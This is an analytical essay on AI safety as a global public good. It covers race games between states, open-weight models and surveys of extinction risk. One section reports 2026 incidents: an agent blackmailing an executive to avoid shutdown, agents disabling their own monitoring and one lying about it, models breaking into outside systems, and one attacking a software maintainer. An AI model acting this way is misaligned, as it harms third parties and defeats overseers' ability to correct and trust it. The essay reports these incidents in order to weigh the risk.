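If three countries contribute 1, 4 and 7, everyone gets 12 under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 7 under the best-shot rule. If contributions must total at least 10, they get the whole benefit, but they would get nothing if the largest contributor cut back from 7 to 4.

In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett sorted global public goods in a similar way. One country could build a system to deflect an asteroid. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease can spread again from any place that still has it. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort, and Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of the book that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference. Barrett also gave a chapter to mutual restraint, or agreements about what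 states should not do. Much of AI regulation belongs in this category, since its purpose is to stop developers from building or releasing something dangerous.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models who contributes when each party weighs only its own benefit against its own cost. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. This extreme result depends on Varian's simple assumptions, but the tendency is general. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. The others gain nothing by doing more than that party, and they can't free ride by doing less because the level would fall with their own effort. But if every party expects the others to do nothing, none of them has a reason to start.

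*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. However, its participants took turns. In Varian's model, taking turns removes the pessimistic outcomes from a weakest-link game, because the second player can see what the first has done and match it. A government that can't see inside a rival's data centres lacks that advantage.

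The supply rule also affects which laws work. Varian showed that under the sum rule, a court can get the right amount of care by making the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. Under the weakest-link rule this doesn't work, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. The remedy is to require a level of care and penalize anyone who falls below it. That is a good economic argument for the common minimum standards that the Venice scientists want. But Varian's courts act after a failure, so a regulator trying to prevent extinction would have to check the level of care in advance.

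### When risks add up

Low extinction risk doesn't follow any of these rules exactly. If each developer has some probability of causing extinction, and these probabilities are independent, humanity survives only if every developer avoids the disaster. With *r*<sub>i</sub> as the risk from developer *i*, the total risk is:

$$R = 1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)\cdots(1 - r_n)$$

Suppose five developers each pose a 2% risk, and regulation cuts that to 0.2% for four of them. The fifth stays outside the regulation and may even become more careless.

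| Situation | Risk from each of four developers | Risk from the fifth | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Four developers regulated | 0.2% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Fifth becomes more careless | 0.2% | 4% | 4.8% |
| All five regulated | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

These totals are very close to the sum of the five risks, because two disasters are very unlikely to coincide when each risk is small. Partial regulation therefore helps a great deal. Even after the fifth developer doubles its risk, the total is half what it was at the start. The fifth developer's risk would have to reach almost 9% to cancel the gain from regulating the others.

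The least careful developer's share of the total risk nevertheless grows from a fifth at the start to more than four-fifths after it has doubled its own risk. By then, removing all the remaining risk from the other four would lower the total by less than one percentage point, while bringing the least careful developer up to their standard would lower it by almost four. A treaty designer could reasonably start with the willing and spend most of the later effort on the unwilling.

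The arithmetic changes if one developer is extremely dangerous. If the fifth developer has a 90% chance of killing everyone, regulating the other four reduces the total risk only from 90.8% to 90.1%. Safety is then nearly a weakest-link good. This helps to explain why people who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone demand a ban that covers every country, while people who think the risk is a few per cent are often content to begin with a coalition, even though the two groups may agree completely about the economics.

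The 9.6% figure rests on a strong assumption that the five developers' risks are independent. If they all used the same training method, and a flaw in it would cause either all of their systems to fail or none, the total risk would be 2%. One team could then remove the whole danger by finding and publishing a fix, which would make safety research a best-shot good.

### Research, rules and testing

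Blomquist and colleagues applied three of the rules to AI safety. They thought common standards need broad participation, basic monitoring is only as good as it is in the weakest jurisdiction, and a breakthrough in proving a system safe could come from one well-funded effort. Another way to sort the goods is by whether people can be excluded from them.

| Good | Closest supply rule | Can suppliers keep others out? |
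|---|---|---|
| Low extinction risk | Sum if each risk is small, weakest link if one developer is very dangerous | No |
| Safety research | Best shot for a breakthrough | Yes, by keeping it secret |
| Rules on developers | Between sum and weakest link | Not from copying the rules, but they can reserve market access for members |
| Testing capacity | Sum | Yes, and each test also uses up evaluators' time |

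For rules on developers, Hirshleifer's formula for the cases in between is the most useful. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

$$X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

A weighted sum is the same as the sum rule if every contribution has a weight of 1, and the same as the weakest-link rule if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. A strict law helps wherever a government enforces it, but the loosest law deserves extra weight because developers can move to the country that has it. Blomquist and colleagues call this "regulatory flight", a form of leakage. The easier it is to move a training run abroad, the closer rules on developers come to a weakest-link good.

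Chip controls may have a participation threshold. Export limits do little while buyers can get equally good chips from another country, but they become effective once the countries that make nearly all of these chips join. A country whose participation would complete this group has a strong reason to join, but it can also demand large concessions in return.

Not every policy fits this framework. Barrett suggested that worldwide bans on some kinds of cloning and genetic enhancement could count as global public goods. Anomaly objected that it is unclear how many people have informed opinions about medical cloning or changing their own genes, and that the framework's users should distinguish what people collectively want from what some moral theory says is desirable. Preventing extinction is about as clear an example of something people collectively want as there could be. A long ban on superintelligence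 is a less clear example, because some people, such as those with a fatal disease, might sincerely prefer to accept the risk of building it.

### When two states would hold back

When the risk is extinction, self-interest doesn't always lead governments to free-ride, although the earlier example of a $10 billion safety programme assumed it would. This is because a government that races also endangers its own people. A game between two states shows when that danger is enough to restrain them.

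Each state either restrains its developers or lets them race. If both show restraint, each gets 3. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 4 and leaves its rival with nothing, and if both race, each gets 1. Racing also brings a risk of extinction. Let *k* be the expected loss to each state when one of them races, and *m* the expected loss when both do. Each state's payoff is then:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
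|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | −*k* |
| **Race** | 4 − *k* | 1 − *m* |

Racing gains a government an extra 1 whether or not its rival races. It also adds a loss, which is *k* if the rival shows restraint and only *m* − *k* if the rival races too. The government therefore has to compare each of these losses with 1.

| Loss from the first racer (*k*) | Extra loss from the second (*m* − *k*) | What the states do |
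|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | Race, whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma) |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Restrain if each trusts the other to do so, otherwise race |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Restrain, whatever the other does |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | One races and the other restrains |

An agreement serves a different purpose in each situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it needs penalties. With *k* at 0.5 and *m* at 0.9, both states race and get 0.1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3. A penalty of slightly more than 0.6 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half the cheats, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

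If a state is willing to restrain its AI developers as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, verification can be enough without penalties. This is the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang have in mind. With *k* at 1.5 and *m* at 2, a state should restrain its developers if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If restraint is best whatever the rival does, governments need only good evidence of the danger, which a scientific panel could supply.

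The formula for total risk makes the stag hunt less likely than it first appears. Suppose each racer independently has a probability *r* of causing extinction, and a state values avoiding extinction at *L*. Then:

$$k = rL \qquad\text{and}\qquad m - k = r(1 - r)L$$

If *r* is 2%, the second racer adds 98% as much expected loss as the first. Restraint then depends on trust only when *k* is between 1 and about 1.02. Below that range the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it each should hold back whatever the other does. Trust matters over a wider range only if the second racer adds much less danger than the first. That could happen if the risk from a single racer is very high, or if both use methods with the same flaw.

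If a government believes that racing carries a 2% risk of human extinction, restraint is the better policy once it considers extinction more than about 50 times as bad as losing the advantage from racing. Nearly any government should think so. If it believes the risk is only one in 10,000, extinction has to be about 10,000 times as bad, and a government that regards coming second as a national catastrophe may decide to race. Whether AI safety suffers from classic free-riding therefore depends partly on how likely extinction is and how much governments value preventing it.

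Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one estimates *k* at 0.5 and the other at 1.5, and both expect a second racer to add nearly as much danger as the first. The less worried government races while the more worried one holds back, so the less worried government gains the advantage and also benefits from its rival's caution. This gives governments a motive to sound less worried than they are.

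In all these cases, *k* and *m* cover only a state's own losses. Neither racing state has to count the losses of the other 190 or so countries, which would also lose everything. A race can therefore be terrible for the world even when it is a sensible gamble for the country that starts it.

### Who might supply it alone

Countries can supply a public good without a world government if those that benefit form what Olson calls a "privileged" group, in which one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. Satellite navigation is one of the examples in Anomaly's review.

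Suppose three of the five developers in the earlier example are American and two are Chinese. If the United States makes its three companies ten times safer, total risk falls from 9.6% to 4.5%. An American government that thought this was worth the cost to its companies could pass the law without other countries' agreement. If China did the same, total risk would fall to 1.0%. The two national laws would achieve as much as a treaty among all governments, provided that no new developers appeared elsewhere.

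The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a subgroup that would gain from supplying the good still has to solve its own free-rider problem. The United States and China would therefore face the two-state game again. But Olson (2008), in *collective action*, explains that two large parties have a reason to bargain because each can see that its behaviour affects the other, whereas in a group of a million nobody notices whether one member contributes.

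One drawback of relying on a privileged group is that it can provide too little of the good. Olson wrote that the party with the greatest demand buys as much as suits it, and everyone who wants less gets that amount free. He called this an "exploitation" of the great by the small. It may be unfair to the great, but it is also risky for everyone else, because the large country stops when further caution is no longer in its own interest and has no reason to count the benefit to Kenya or Brazil.

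The other drawback is that the countries best placed to reduce the risk also give up the most by doing so. A country with no frontier developers gives up little by supporting very strict rules, but it has nobody to restrain. The United States has the developers, but restraining them would delay its profits and military advantages. A state is privileged only if it would gain more from providing the good than it would give up, and the Trump administration plainly doesn't believe this is true of strict regulation.

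Other countries could change that calculation with what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or punish a party according to whether it contributes. They might offer access to their markets, as the Venice scientists proposed, or share the cost of testing. An international body could help by confirming that each member does what it agreed to do. That is a reason to create an inspectorate for the countries that host frontier developers, and perhaps a fund to which others contribute. The economics of public goods doesn't by itself provide a reason to give one agency authority over AI everywhere.

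### Safety work that also raises capability

Much safety research doesn't fit the standard theory, which assumes that a public good is separate from whatever its suppliers are competing over. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. This method can make a model safer, but it also improves the model's performance.

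Companies will pay for safety work that improves their products, so the usual prediction that markets supply too little of a public good applies least to this work. The shortage should be worst for safety work with no commercial use, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored. Public money would do more good if it funded such work first.

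But research that also raises capability can cancel its own safety benefit. Suppose a new method halves the risk from each of five developers, from 2% to 1%, but also makes advanced AI easier to build, so five more companies reach the frontier. With ten developers at 1% each, the total risk is still about 9.6%, even though each of the original five is safer than before.

Blomquist and colleagues tried to separate safety work from work on capability. They thought outsiders could credibly make this distinction for incident procedures, access controls, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content. They found safety and capability much more closely connected in alignment research (which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), in making systems more reliable, and in methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Unfortunately, these areas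 include much of the research on losing control of AI. Companies can also describe ordinary product development in these areas as safety work, which critics call "safety-washing".

A company can keep a safety method secret from its rivals, but it can't protect itself from the consequences of their accidents. This gives it a reason to share safety methods that doesn't apply to its other trade secrets.

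Governments have acted on that reasoning before. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Few AI safety methods can be shared as easily without revealing how the AI itself works.

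Blomquist and colleagues worry that companies might invest less in safety if they were forced to publish the methods they had paid to develop. A government could avoid this by funding the research or buying the method, and then publishing it. Since a breakthrough is a best-shot good, one country could fund the work for everyone, although each would prefer that someone else pay.

### Models anyone can download

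Downloadable AI models are close to being global public goods themselves. One company can download a copy without leaving less for others, and the developer can't stop anyone from using the model after release, which also makes its dangers hard to contain.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese models of this kind. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely such models are used.

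The House Homeland Security Committee pointed out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the investigators compared the trend to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American networks. But inspectors can find a radio on a tower more easily than a renamed model inside another product.

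The most worrying evidence concerns a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committee, anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its comparison deserves some caution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, found that the model was the most capable downloadable model so far at cyberattacks, but this doesn't confirm that it equals Mythos Preview.

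After an open release, total risk depends on everyone who can run the system, since any of them could make a dangerous mistake or cause deliberate harm. If five careful developers each have a risk of 0.2%, the total is about 1%. If fifty operators can run similar systems at the same individual risk, the total is about 9.5%, almost as high as when the five developers were careless. Many of the fifty would also have removed the safeguards.

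For misuse, then, safety is close to a weakest-link good. If four countries prohibit the release of a dangerous model and a fifth allows it, people in all five can download it. A national ban on using the model may keep it out of large companies, but it won't stop a criminal. An effective restriction has to apply before release, in the country where the developer works. The United States therefore needs China's cooperation to control models that Chinese companies give away.

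The investigation is weaker evidence that regulation itself causes leakage. American companies told the committees that they chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They were not escaping strict American safety rules, but the investigation shows how easily they could switch if such rules made American models more expensive. The committees want American developers to offer competitive models that companies can download and adapt, which would reduce dependence on China but increase the number of powerful models that nobody can withdraw after release.

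Downloadable models usually trail the most advanced ones by some months, so rules on frontier developers still allow time to prepare. The committee warned that a comfortable six-month gap no longer exists in cybersecurity. Developers can also restrict access to future models, even though they can't recall those already released. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would reduce the spread of dangerous capabilities even if Beijing imposed it for commercial or military reasons.

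### What rivals could share

The United States and China would find it easier to cooperate on safety research that doesn't help either of them build better weapons or overtake the other. Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas for the risk that joint work would raise AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They judged verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

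| Area | Something rivals could develop together | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A way to confirm how much computing a training run used | Inspectors might learn about chips or security systems |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States might shape standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to build something dangerous |
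| Evaluations | Better tests for false or biased answers | Tests for cyberattacks or weapons could reveal secrets |

Verification works well because it can confirm a claim while revealing little else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries accepted observation flights over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that a data centre had stayed below a computing limit without seeing the model. A partner might try to hide a flaw in the inspection tools so it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws.

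Evaluations are harder to share because a good test is designed to draw out a model's best performance. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival that learned a better technique of this kind from a joint test could use it to improve its own models. Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish basic testing protocols, which are separable from capability, from evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning, which are not.

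These are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much information leaks from actual joint projects, and they left the benefits of cooperation in each area for others to study. But there is plenty of experience to draw on. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, and the United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed ways to verify nuclear tests during the Cold War.

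The research that is easiest to share would mostly reduce the risk indirectly. For example, a method for measuring computing could let two governments that distrust each other agree to a limit that makes AI systems safer. Tests of whether a model can help to make a pandemic virus are much more directly relevant to extinction, but they are among the hardest to share because they require knowledge that governments want to keep secret. A common definition of an AI incident requires no such knowledge, and the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September needs that definition to work well.

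## How likely is extinction, and what is prevention worth?

A government's reasons to restrain its AI developers depend partly on how likely it thinks extinction is, and experts disagree widely about that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Surveys show where most opinion lies between them, but the questions in nearly all of them describe slightly different disasters.

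### What AI researchers expect

The best-known estimate of extinction risk is 5%, from an October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered most of them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

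Each participant received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All participants also estimated the probability that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with extinction given as the example.

| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
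|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| AI that outdoes people at every task has an extremely bad effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

The shares in the last column come from the journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025. The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

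The medians are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers asked only about loss of control gave a median of 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. Different people answered each question, but the questions were assigned at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Perhaps a disaster seems more probable when the question describes how it would happen.

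Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) to critics, many of whom suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

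She concedes that the questions don't separate extinction from disempowerment, and that some participants mentioned outcomes other than extinction. The 5% figure therefore also covers a future in which machines permanently ruled billions of living people, which makes it closer to an estimate of existential risk. These researchers' estimate of extinction alone can't be higher than 5% and is probably lower.

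AI researchers aren't trained forecasters either. In 2023 they expected AI to take about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve, although an AI system that is good at mathematics isn't necessarily dangerous.

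### Forecasters with a track record

The 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who are people who did unusually well at predicting events in past competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, organised it. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 169 participants. They exchanged arguments over several months and had incentives to be both accurate and persuasive.

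The tournament's definition of extinction was stricter than Grace's, since it required the human population to fall below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The experts' median is imprecise because there were only about 30 of them. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'.

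The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the experts and superforecasters on 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. That is a modest reason to give the experts' higher estimate some extra weight, but a forecast of extinction depends on how people and governments react as well as on what AI can do.

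For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other after further argument. The participants looked for near-term events that might change their minds, and one of the best candidates was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

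The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI might become that dangerous.

### The newest surveys

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had published papers on AI and asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and 4% named alignment and control.

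The researchers report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts reports 4%. Both figures are arithmetically correct. About 7.6% of those invited started the survey, but only 4,260 people, or 4.3%, completed it, consented and were included in the analysis.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets, and they criticise Grace's questions for hiding how uncertain researchers are. But the two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. A homeowner may likewise worry most about the mortgage and still insure the house against a fire with a one-in-300 chance each year. O'Donovan's survey is better evidence about what researchers think deserves attention first, and Grace's is better evidence about whether they dismiss extinction.

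Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. "Rapid" meant that AI could match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe of this size could still leave more than seven billion survivors, so the experts' estimates of extinction should be lower.

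For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. On average, they gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. This is not an estimate of extinction risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The institute's panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress.

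Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers Grace's question. The 10% estimate is twice the researchers' median, but it adds little evidence about the danger because the models learned from text people wrote, including earlier estimates of this risk.

### Why wording and selection matter

The examples and answer format used in a question can also change estimates enormously. In another study, college graduates asked for a percentage gave a median of about 5% for existential risk from AI. Others were shown examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "one in X". Their median was about one in 15 million.

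Grace doubts that the researchers' 5% stands for a number as small as one in a million. She argues that someone who meant that and preferred whole numbers would have written 0% or 1%. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but nobody seems to have given AI researchers the version of the question with the lightning example.

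The questions can also influence opinion before anyone answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Open-ended questions avoid that problem but can't produce a probability.

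Who answers the survey matters just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted Grace's question for the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about extinction than most, although the organisers also changed the wording and AI had improved since Grace's survey. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that three-quarters of its respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while 38% of Grace's researchers gave them at least 10%.

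| Who answered | Disaster | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Any time | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, assuming slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
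| AI experts, 2026, assuming rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Any time | 40–60% |

The medians range from 0.38% to 10%, excluding the Harvard audience. A government shouldn't treat any of them as a measurement, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on them at all. But the estimates show that concern about a disaster on this scale is common among people who work on AI, and that even a fairly sceptical group of forecasters put the risk far above one in a million.

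### What AI systems did in 2026

Everyone in these surveys answered before the 2026 incidents that companies have disclosed since July. Those incidents involved real computers belonging to other people. Until this year, most of the evidence that AI might act against its developers' wishes came from staged tests, which sceptics could fairly call contrived. In one, Anthropic gave a model control of a fictional company's email, and the model threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown.

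By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Four days after the count reached 19, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

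Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they had internet access by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

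In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm. When it repeated the scenario, the rate of attacks didn't fall even if the model was told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also found that newer Claude models attacked less, but more often said that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could therefore mean that the models have become safer or only that they recognised the test.

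An argument that loss of control will end in extinction needs at least five links:

1. Developers build AI far more capable than people.
2. An AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend.
3. It continues despite their instructions and safeguards.
4. People cannot stop it, even with the help of other AI systems.
5. It kills everyone, including people in remote places.

The incidents are strong evidence that AI systems act in unintended ways. They are also some evidence that instructions and safeguards don't reliably prevent this, and the strongest cases are those where agents weakened their own monitoring. A model can evidently identify an action as harmful and still take it.

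But people did stop these systems. The delay in Australia shows that discovery can take months, which would be dangerous with a more capable system. Nobody can count the incidents that remain undiscovered. None of the known systems tried to keep control of anything against determined human opposition, and most seem to have been pursuing a task someone had given them rather than a lasting goal of their own. No incident tested whether an AI system could kill everyone or would try to.

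Multiplying the probabilities of the links shows how much this matters. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction by this route is about 3%:

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

If someone raises the probabilities of the second and third links to 90% because of the incidents, the total rises to about 10%, a large increase. It can't exceed 12.5% unless one of the other three links also becomes more likely. Someone who thinks that killing everyone is nearly impossible, even for a very capable AI system, could accept every report from 2026 and still put the risk close to zero.

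The incidents provide less evidence about the other routes to extinction. Good hacking skills would help a person who wanted to misuse AI, but engineering a pandemic requires different abilities, and none of these cases involved armed forces racing each other into a war.

### The value of a small reduction

Government agencies often decide how much to spend on reducing a small risk of death, for example by making a road safer. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for safety. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

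The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, a policy that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans:

$$340{,}000{,}000 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = \$3.4 \text{ trillion}$$

This is more than a tenth of the country's annual output, and it leaves out people abroad and future generations. The amount is the same whether the policy reduces the total risk from 5% to 4.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

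What it does depend on is the assumption that the policy works.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Value to Americans |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.001 percentage points | $34 billion |
| 0.00001 percentage points | $340 million |

Nobody has measured how much any AI law reduces extinction risk, so an advocate could choose almost any of these rows. A policy might also do harm, perhaps by driving development to a less careful country. If a treaty has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value falls to $680 billion, and at even odds it falls to zero.

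In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more prevention than governments provide. They propose measures against pandemics, AI and other dangers. They expect these measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On the calculation above, spending $400 billion to prevent extinction pays for itself if it reduces the risk by about 0.012 percentage points, or roughly one in 8,500.

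Their argument is attractive because governments would only have to apply a method they already use for roads and medicines, and voters wouldn't have to accept any theory about the value of future people. Shulman and Thornley think concern for future generations would justify a little more spending, for example on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. That method alone wouldn't justify the refuges, because they would save too few people now alive. The weak point is the estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement.

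If they are right, the United States has good reason to pay for a lot of prevention on its own, even if every other country free-rides. But it would still do too little for the world, which has about 24 times as many people. Norway's 5.6 million people would gain $56 billion from the same 0.1-point reduction. Norway has no frontier developers to restrain, so its government could sensibly offer part of that sum to countries that do.

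### Growth against safety

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept for the growth AI might bring. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have reached.

They should continue while a year's growth is worth more than a year's risk. If *g* is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, they should stop when:

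$$v = \frac{g}{\delta} = \frac{0.10}{0.01} = 10$$

In Jones's example, *v* starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra money. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing at every income, people should use AI for 40 years. The cumulative risk of extinction would be about one in three, and if they survived they would be about 55 times richer. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which is another common assumption, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 4%.

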